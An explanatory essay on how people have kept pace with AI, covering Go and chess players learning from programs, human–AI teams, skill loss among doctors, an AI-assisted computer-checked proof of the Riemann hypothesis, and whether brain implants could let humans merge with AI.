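Before AlphaGo, trying something new usually put a player at a slight disadvantage, but afterwards that disadvantage almost disappeared. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move would come to about 18 points if the gains simply added up.

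Some of the improvement was copying. About 40% of all the moves in the study matched KataGo's choice. But the other 60% also improved after 2016, and so did the moves players made just after an opponent played a move KataGo would not have chosen. Moves 21 to 50 got better too, even though 99% of games had left every known sequence by move 21, which makes memorising the right reply almost impossible.

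These tests show that the players did more than repeat memorised moves. The tests are less effective at ruling out looser kinds of copying, since a player who had memorised another program's favourite move, or KataGo's second choice, would count as thinking independently. There was also no comparison group of professionals who avoided AI. Still, it is hard to think of anything other than AI that could have ended 66 years of near-stagnation at that moment.

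How players studied seems to have mattered. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of professional games, found that players improved once they could observe a program's reasoning, but not when they could see only its moves. Analysis software now shows a program's candidate moves, its predicted continuation of the game and each side's estimated chance of winning.

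### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract chess ideas directly from the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned the game by playing against itself.

When AlphaZero examines a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. For each position along the way, its neural network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, *v*. Multiplying each of the network's numbers, *z*, by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They then looked for weights that gave the preferred line at least as high a score as the rejected line at every step *t*:

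*v* · *z*(preferred, *t*) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected, *t*)

The researchers minimized the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero and leaves only those needed for the concept. For concepts that consist of avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced far too many candidates, and most were useless or already familiar. The researchers filtered them in three steps:

1. They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. An idea that separates the two versions is one that AlphaZero learned late.
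2. They used each concept to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept the concept only if this student got better at positions it had not seen. They also required a student that had rarely chosen AlphaZero's move before the lesson. That requirement eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
3. They tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept better than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

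Four of the world's best players then took part in a test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues give the results as percentages without naming the players. Converted into numbers of puzzles, they are:

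| Player | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, although the fourth player gained only one puzzle. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. When the researchers trained the student network, they also tried random positions from AlphaZero's games, to see how much any good lesson would help. They did not do this with the grandmasters, who may have learned only to distrust the natural-looking move. The study also did not test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

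In one puzzle the obvious move was to develop a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where it tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and only then moved it to the good square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of the opponent's king, and in one continuation this made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Teaching did not seem to work at all for another concept, which put space and active pieces ahead of winning back lost material.

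The players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on old habits. People also have a good reason to prefer simple positions, because they can calculate far fewer continuations than AlphaZero.

### How far ahead the machines are

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how many points they will score against each other, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect

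1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the highest rating any person has achieved, while rating lists put the best programs at around 3,600. With a gap of 720 points, Carlsen at his peak could expect about 1.6 points from 100 games, or roughly three draws and 97 losses. The comparison is rough, because programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other. In Go, top professionals usually need a head start of at least two stones to have a fair chance.

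People can still beat strong Go programs by exploiting their weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, without a computer's help during play. He used a strategy from another program, which researchers had trained specifically to beat KataGo. The strategy works because KataGo misjudges the danger to its own stones when they form a ring. Pelrine could learn it because it needs little calculation, but a competent human opponent would notice the threat in time. Players have learned a good deal from machines without coming close to matching their performance.

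### Human–machine teams

People who can't beat the machines might still add something to them, as the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Licklider had kept a record of his working time and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, for example by looking things up and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this routine work while people set the goals, asked the questions and judged the answers.

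Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He cited an estimate that machines would be able to solve important military problems alone by about 1980, which would leave some 15 years to use the partnership, though he wrote that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

In 1998 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but the match with computers ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to win an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, defeating teams that included grandmasters. Their strength was knowing which program to trust in which kind of position, and when to make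 it look deeper.

As programs improved, their human partners had less to correct. Correspondence chess still allows players to consult programs and spend days on a move, but nearly all games between its best players now end in draws.

A human partner's value falls quickly as an AI system improves. Suppose the system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, and a person working independently is right 80% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 for the AI's answer and 4 to 1 for the person's, so if they disagree it is better to follow the person. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the odds for its answer are 99 to 1. Three such people who all disagreed with it would produce odds of only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 against it, so it would take four, at 256 to 1, to justify overruling it.

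Experiments outside chess show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two partners alone, by an effect size of 0.23. Compared with the better partner alone, working together brought a gain of 0.46 where people outperformed the AI and a loss of 0.54 where the AI outperformed people.

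Two of the experiments illustrate the difference. In one, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73% of the time, and together they reached 90%. In the other, people spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 69%. People who were good at the task could apparently tell when to accept the AI's advice, while people who were bad at it overruled the AI when they should not have.

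Vaccaro and colleagues found losses mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, looked more promising, but they made up only about a tenth of the results. All the experiments date from before July 2023, so they provide little evidence of how people work with current systems. AI has since become much stronger, so it presumably outperforms its human partner more often.

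People and AI can also work separately and then pool their answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of doctors alone or models alone, because people and machines tended to make different mistakes. De Prony's office relied on the same principle when it had two clerks calculate each sheet, and it had problems when their errors were not independent. The benefit will shrink if AI makes fewer mistakes, or if doctors look at its answer before they give their own.

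### Doctors who lost practice

Relying on AI can also make people worse at the task itself. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who used a camera to check patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

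The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and it matters because doctors can remove adenomas before they become dangerous.

The study can't prove that AI caused the fall. The two periods had different patients, and the doctors were much busier in the second, when they also examined 734 patients with AI. They found adenomas in only 25.3% of those patients, a lower rate than they had achieved earlier without AI. This suggests that tiredness or a different mix of patients explains at least part of the decline.

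If the loss is real, the contrast with Go may come from how people used the machine. Go professionals study with a program but have to play without one, so they get constant practice at deciding for themselves. The doctors used the AI while they worked, and it pointed out what they would otherwise have had to look for. People who check AI systems could lose their skill in the same way if they let another AI find the mistakes.

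### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians fell behind machines later than chess and Go players did, but the gap became obvious in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the prime numbers. A known formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error is less than √*x* × ln *x* / 8π for all but small *x*. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, where this limit is about 1.1 million and the actual error is 38,263. Computers can confirm such cases one at a time, but a proof is needed to cover all of them.

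In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a different new result, which Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then worked to understand. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a timeline in which the successful work began on 6 October and ended on 16 November. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

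By his own account, Alpöge chose the direction. He saw how two different ideas worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof uses a long chain of constructions, and Claude suggested how long to make it: about √*X* links for a sum over primes up to *X*. Alpöge admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered all the mathematics around it. This was close to the division of labour Licklider had in mind, except that the machine did a large part of the thinking as well as the preparation.

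### What a computer check guarantees

Alpöge released the proof in Lean instead of publishing a paper. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version runs to about 60,000 pages. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write every step precisely enough for a computer to check. Its core is a small program called the kernel, which, like Turing's clerk, applies a fixed set of rules to one step at a time and rejects any step the rules do not allow.

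The proof had 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. It still took only a day to certify. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- **The statement is right.** A perfect proof of the wrong sentence would be worthless. Experts had already written and examined a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
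- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version, in case a changed definition had made it easier.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, all accepted it. Two of them come with a proof that they cannot accept a false one.

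Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, ran separate checks and found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumption.

This method lets people keep pace with AI in the sense of being able to check its work. They had to examine only the very short statement rather than the 17 million lines, and programs far simpler than Claude checked the rest. But the method needs a goal that someone can write down exactly in advance. For most of what AI systems do, such as giving medical advice or running a business, nobody knows how to do that.

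Proofs without a Lean version can be in a worse position. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months, but within about eight hours of its release, readers using AI models reported problems in it, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

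### Understanding why it is true

Checking a proof shows that a theorem is true but does not explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems in two editions. At five seconds a line, without pausing or sleeping, a person would need the following time to read each version:

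| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 2.7 years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 17 days |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 4.4 days |

The compact edition is about 220 times shorter than the original, short enough for one determined person to read. But reading every line would not mean understanding the proof, just as de Prony's clerks did not come to understand logarithms by adding up columns of them. Five seconds is also very little time for a dense line of Lean, and the edition that Sernau's team intended for readers is four times as long as the compact one.

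A proof's length is a poor guide to how much there is to understand. When Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, 129 pages became 13 million lines (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). Mathematicians had understood the original for decades. It is shorter partly because it relies on results that readers can look up, whereas everything must be spelled out in Lean.

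*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 parts and summarises the argument in three steps. Riemann had linked the error in the prime-counting formula to the *zeros* of a certain function, the points where it equals zero. His hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single vertical line. The first step shows that certain sums over primes stay below a limit across very long stretches of numbers. The second shows that there can't be a zero to the right of the line, because it would push the sums over that limit. The third uses a symmetry to rule out zeros on the left, since each would have a mirror image on the right.

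The second and third steps use ideas that specialists know well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which draws on a huge range of modern number theory. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, but so far it reduces the main estimate to thirteen assumptions without proving any of them outright. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

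The mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how well people had "digested" them, and placed the Riemann proof last. The one advantage Tao (2026) saw, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, was that mathematicians could at least ask a human author questions. In a lecture earlier in the year, he had argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining and simplifying proofs. AI is taking over some of that work too. Rubinstein wrote the guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems.

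Readers also need to know whether an explanation describes the proof the computer checked. In a paper from October 2026 that Torres summarises, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined a result OpenAI had announced about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the written proof and the Lean proof were different arguments, so successfully checking one gave no evidence that the other was right.

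## Brain implants and the rate of human thought

Anyone who wants to understand an AI-written proof has to read it, and reading is slow. A *brain-computer interface*, a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it, might seem to offer a way around that limit. Surgeons have implanted these devices mainly in people with paralysis, who use them to move a cursor or communicate. Some companies that make them hope that a fast enough connection will one day let healthy people join their minds to an AI system instead of competing with it.

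### Musk's argument for Neuralink

The entrepreneur Elon Musk helped to found the implant company Neuralink in 2016. His argument for it has four premises:

1. People think much faster than they can speak or type.
2. The slow connection between brain and computer is therefore what holds people back when they work with machines.
3. A faster connection would allow a symbiosis, in which a person and an AI system think as one.
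4. People who were part of such a symbiosis would stay relevant, however capable AI became.

The neuroscience paper *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes Musk as saying in 2018 that people have "a bandwidth problem" and that communicating through one's fingers is "just too slow". *Bandwidth* is the amount of information a connection can carry per second. Musk fears that without more bandwidth, people will fall so far behind AI that they end up like house cats, a comparison he made in 2016.

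Neuralink's work so far is medical. The company says it aims to restore independence to people with unmet medical needs today and "unlock human potential tomorrow". Its N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 thin threads. According to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*, 21 people had joined its trials by January 2026, most of them with paralysis. Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* reports that Musk planned to start high-volume production in 2026, with almost entirely automated surgery.

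Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, announced in January 2026 that it wants to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to increase people's abilities, agency and experience. The company thinks this will require interfaces with several orders of magnitude more bandwidth than today's. It hopes to avoid implants in brain tissue by connecting to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes and sending signals by ultrasound.

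### How fast people think

Testing the premise that people think faster than they can speak or type requires a way to measure both. Zheng and Meister use the *information rate*, the number of bits per second that a person takes in or expresses. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits, so a person who picks one of 1,024 possibilities every second is working at 10 bits per second. In the game Twenty Questions, a player thinks of something and the others try to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Twenty good questions can distinguish about a million things. Thinking of one of them therefore takes about 20 bits, and a player who does so in a few seconds is working at 10 bits per second at most.

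An expert typist copying a manuscript can type 120 words a minute, or two a second. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, each keystroke might seem to carry nearly five bits. But English is very predictable, and a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character adds only about one bit. The typist's rate is therefore

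2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. How hard they hit each key does not change the text, so it does not count as information.

Zheng and Meister collected similar estimates for many other activities.

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
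| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters each time the eyes pause | 28–45 |
| Speaking | recordings in 17 languages | 39 |
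| Recognising objects | half-second glimpses | 30–50 |

By the same measure, Aaryan Shukla, the mental multiplication champion, entered the answers for his record at about 3.4 bits per second, counting about 160 digits with ten possibilities each.

The estimates range from about 5 to 50, so 10 bits per second is only a rough average. Some of the differences come from the methods. The figure of 39 for speech counts much of the predictable content that Shannon's estimate removes, and at one bit per character, English speech comes to only 13. The reading figure also looks high. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a typical speed for non-fiction of 238 words a minute, which would be about 20 bits per second.

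Other methods also produce low numbers. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the ability to select what matters has a capacity of three to four bits per second. The estimate is based on the mistakes people made when the researchers varied how unpredictable a set of images was and how long people saw them. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) presents evidence that the rate is not the same for every task. People who followed a target with their movements processed more information when the task was harder, but this does not suggest that anyone can think hundreds of times faster.

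The senses are far faster than thought. One colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million such cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The brain receives roughly 100 million times as much information as a person uses to decide what to do. Zheng and Meister think people mistake the range of thoughts they could have for the thoughts they do have, which they call "the Musk illusion". In the next second a person could think or do any one of about a thousand things, and it feels as if all of them were happening at once. They predict that, with an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate he could already reach by telephone.

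Musk is partly right that fingers are slow. In a Finnish study of 168,000 people, described in The New York Times (2024), the average typing speed was 51 words a minute, or about four bits per second. Most people could triple that rate without an implant by speaking into a microphone at 160 words a minute.

### One thought at a time

The senses are fast because they do many things at once. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain in parallel, and the first visual area analyses them in about 10,000 modules, each handling one small patch of the scene. But conscious thought seems to deal with one thing after another. When people have to react to two signals in quick succession, their second reaction is delayed until they have dealt with the first signal. At a party they can follow any of several conversations, but only one at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one by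 one, although a player who could consider them all together would have a huge advantage.

There is no agreed explanation for the limit on the rate of human thought. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely, because a realistic computer model of a simple decision needs only about 2,000 neurons, and the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and decisions, has about a billion. Zheng and Meister suggest that the limit goes back to the first nervous systems, which may have steered small sea creatures towards the smell of food. An animal can be in only one place and move in one direction, so it needs to solve only one such problem at a time, and human thought may have inherited this design. They also wonder whether many of the neurons are needed for switching between tasks. Making a cup of tea, for example, involves 45 small subtasks.

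Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, suggests that the rest of the body may help explain the speed of human thought. The largest mammal brains have several thousand times the volume of the smallest, but their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. One possible reason is that muscles work in much the same way in all mammals, so the brain has to send commands at a pace they can follow. A brain that evolved to work at the body's pace may not be able to think hundreds of times faster just because it is connected to a computer.

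The neuroscientist Anthony Zador says in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that perhaps no amount of engineering can overcome the limit on how fast people think. That may be too pessimistic, since engineers might find a way around the limit if they knew its cause. But for now they would not know which part of the brain to speed up.

### Could there be a faster stream of thought?

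The best-known objection to the estimate is that it leaves out everything people do without thinking. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the rate would be "vastly higher" if it included the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Xie and Alanwar summarise a longer version of this objection, in which Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system.

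In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, imagines a body with 14 groups of joints, each of which can be in any of ten positions and changes ten times a second. Describing its posture would take 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This is too high for a real body, because joints tend to move together and people's posture rarely changes much in a tenth of a second. But even a much lower figure would be well above 10 bits per second.

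This matters to anyone designing an artificial arm, but it does not help Musk's argument much. The signals that keep people upright are not ideas they are struggling to communicate to a computer. Sauerbrei himself finds the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

A stronger case for Musk's argument is that people may have a fast stream of conscious thought that never reaches their mouths or fingers. The Rubik's cube record is evidence against this. Tommy Cherry inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, then solved it blindfolded in a little over seven. If his hands had been the main obstacle, he should have needed far less time to take in the cube than to turn it. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister uses the similar rates of perception and movement to argue that neither the fingers nor the larynx is the bottleneck.

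But Cherry also had to memorise what he saw, so his time may reflect memory more than thinking. People recognise objects three to five times as fast as they type, without having to memorise anything. Jiang notes that all the estimates come from people acting through their bodies, and regards the size of any hidden stream as an open question. The question is hard to test because a thought that never affects what someone does leaves nothing to count. But to be useful to an AI system, a thought has to be definite enough to favour one option over another. Researchers measuring such choices have found at most a few tens of bits per second.

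### What implants can do

Most speech implants record from the brain area that controls the face and mouth muscles. As the user tries to speak, software estimates which speech sounds the brain activity represents. A language model then turns the sounds into the most likely words, the way a phone corrects typos. The words appear on a screen, and a computer voice can read them out.

The table shows how these systems have developed. The last column uses Zheng and Meister's figure of one bit per character, with no deduction for errors.

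| System | Words per minute | Words wrong | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, 2021 | 18 | – | 1.5 |
| Speech, 125,000-word vocabulary, 2023 | 62 | 24% | 5.2 |
| Speech, 1,024-word vocabulary, 2023 | 78 | 25.5% | 6.5 |
| Speech, long-term home use, 2026 | 56 | under 1% on set sentences | 4.7 |
| Speech, Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 6.3 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | – | 13 |

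The handwriting system let a paralysed person write 90 characters a minute by imagining the movements of a pen. Brown University (2023) gives its speed as 18 words a minute. Pat Bennett, the user who reached 62 words a minute, volunteered for the same trial after reading about that work. She has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. According to Stanford Medicine (2023), a surgeon placed four small sensors in her brain in March 2022, and she practised with the researchers twice a week for four months to train the software.

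The system that reached 78 words a minute had a much smaller vocabulary, as *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* notes. It still got a quarter of the words wrong, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

The best evidence that an implant can be useful in everyday life comes from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, about a man with ALS who used one at home for nearly two years. He used the system for more than 3,800 hours without a researcher present, talked to his family and friends through it, and kept a full-time job. He produced nearly two million words, which would take about 580 hours at his average speed. On sentences the researchers chose, the system got more than 99% of the words right. In his own conversations,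 he judged 92% of his sentences at least mostly correct. According to *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), that figure includes sentences he had corrected himself.

Neuralink announced its first speech results in October 2026. A person with ALS reached 75 words a minute within a week of starting to use the implant, with about one word in 17 wrong, according to *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. These figures are impressive for a first week, but they come from one participant. The company did not say whether that person was reading out set sentences, which is easier to do quickly than deciding what to say. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people who have lost the ability to communicate because of ALS, a stroke or a spinal cord injury.

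Other groups are trying to make conversation more natural. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease had used its first speech implant to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of California, Davis, turned brain signals directly into a voice for a 46-year-old man with ALS, and how a 58-year-old former singer with the disease sang a musical scale.

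Direct voice synthesis lets the user control timing and tone, but no language model corrects the words. In one study, listeners picked the right sentence from six options 94% of the time. When they transcribed the speech without options, they typically got about 44% of the words wrong.

Implants also work much worse for some patients. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* lists a 2026 study of a person who was almost completely paralysed, breathed with a ventilator and had long been unable to speak. In the best session with an unrestricted vocabulary, the system got 48% of the words wrong.

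The top speed of these implants rose from 18 to 78 words a minute between 2021 and 2023 but has not increased since. Recent progress has been in accuracy and reliability. Speed may have levelled off partly because people with failing muscles are slow when they attempt to speak, so a healthy user might do better. But healthy people can already speak about twice as fast as the best of these systems, without an operation.

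Devices that do not need surgery are even further behind. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured how fast people could select on-screen targets with an interface worn on the head. They managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with it, compared with about 5 to 6 with a mouse.

### Signals, states and messages

Companies often describe an implant's bandwidth by its number of electrodes. Jiang argues that this confuses three quantities: the signals the device records, the mental states software can decode from them, and the messages the user confirms.

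Even a fairly quiet neuron in the brain's outer layer transmits about 10 bits per second, according to Zheng and Meister. If each of the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's N1 recorded one such neuron, the implant would collect about 10,000 bits per second. A user producing 75 words a minute would express only about six bits per second. Most of the recorded information would be unrelated to those words or would duplicate information from other neurons.

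The extra electrodes are still useful. Angle compares the problem to photographing a car's number plate. The plate contains only a few characters, but nobody could read them in a photo from a camera with eight pixels. Similarly, an implant may need thousands of signals to identify one word reliably. However, each doubling of the number of electrodes brings only about the same improvement as the one before, so further gains get harder to achieve.

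With more signals, software can decode more states, including some that the user does not want to share. A person may prepare an angry reply and then decide against it, or silently read a sign without meaning to say anything. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which software decoded some of the silent inner speech of people with speech implants, using signals from the same brain area as attempted speech. One solution it describes is a password that the user must think before the decoder starts. The password prevents constant decoding, but once the decoder is on, it must still distinguish messages from passing thoughts.

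According to Jiang, a decoded state becomes a message only when the user has selected it, recognised it and agreed to express it, which takes time. If an AI system could guess a whole paragraph from the user's first few words, the user could produce text much faster than anyone can type, but would still have to read the paragraph before approving it. At 238 words a minute, the reading speed given by Xie and Alanwar, reading it would be one and a half times as fast as talking. Approving the paragraph unread would be faster, but the words would then be the AI system's rather than the user's.

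The premise that the connection is people's main limit is therefore true for someone who can't speak or move, but mostly false for a healthy person. A better interface could save a healthy user some effort and perhaps double or triple their speed. Merge Labs' increase of several orders of magnitude might produce better brain recordings, but there is no evidence that people have hundreds of times more to communicate.

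### Getting information into the brain

Musk's argument is mainly about output from the brain, but symbiosis would also require the AI system to send information back. For people who can see, a screen already delivers information far faster than they can absorb it. The optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second, while a reader takes in a few tens of bits per second. Sending the same text through electrodes would not make it easier to understand.

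Attempts to replace the eye show how hard it is to send even simple information this way. In some forms of blindness, the light-sensitive cells die but the nerve cells behind them survive, so companies implanted electrodes that stimulated the surviving cells with signals from a camera. According to Zheng and Meister, all the patients remained legally blind, and the main companies later went out of business. Zheng and Meister suggest having a computer describe the scene in words instead, since people only use a few bits of it at a time. Angle agrees that a description is more useful today, but argues that blind people may want to see their children's faces and not just hear about them. That is a good reason to continue the medical research, but it has little to do with keeping pace with AI.

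The more ambitious idea is to write knowledge straight into memory, which is difficult because a brain does not store knowledge as a file. The idea is attractive because downloading is much faster than learning. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire about four gigabytes, which a home internet connection can download in about five minutes.

As far as neuroscientists know, memories depend on the strengths of the connections between neurons. The brain has about 100 trillion of these connections, or 100 billion for each electrode in an N1 implant. To add a fact, an engineer would have to know which connections to change, and by how much, without damaging other memories that depend on the same ones. The right changes would also differ from person to person, because people learn the same idea from different experiences. Xie and Alanwar cite a study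 that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of ordinary nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people.

Skills are no easier to copy. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose ability depends on the shape and strength of the hands, the feel of the keys, and years of hearing and correcting mistakes. Copying a pianist's brain activity into another person's brain would not give that person the pianist's fingers. Brain stimulation might still help people learn faster, for instance by giving them better feedback as they practise. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract concepts could ever be written directly into the brain. Nobody has done this, and an implant that looked up facts and presented them in words would do what a phone already does.

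### Who would be in charge

Musk's final premise is that joining with AI would keep people relevant. Even if engineers built a fast connection, that would depend on what the human part of the combined mind contributed.

Suppose the AI part considers a million possible actions and offers the person the best eight. Choosing one out of a million takes about 20 bits. The AI part supplies about 17 of them by ruling out all but eight, and the person supplies the other three. The person makes the final decision, but only from options the AI part selected, and may not be able to tell whether a better one is missing. As in human–AI chess teams, the person's contribution would become less useful as the AI improved.

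Musk answered this in a 2017 interview with the writer Tim Urban, comparing the AI part to the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which does most of a person's complicated thinking. The cortex is much cleverer than the older limbic system, which is involved in hunger, fear and desire, yet much of its activity goes towards satisfying those drives. In the same way, a cleverer AI layer could serve the human brain beneath it.

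The comparison shows that the most intelligent part of a system does not have to set the system's goals. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in the same body, and neither can survive without the other. A company would supply an AI layer and could change it with an update, and the layer might keep working after its user died. The cortex also does not always obey the limbic system, as when a hungry person keeps to a diet.

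A person can be in charge of a machine without a fast connection to it. A few words can start a great deal of work, because the listener already shares the language and much of the background. In principle, one bit is enough to tell a machine to stop. Knowing when to send that bit is the hard part, because it depends on understanding what the machine is doing.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to the whole plan. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere. He would rather build AI systems that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to ask for guidance and to let people switch them off.

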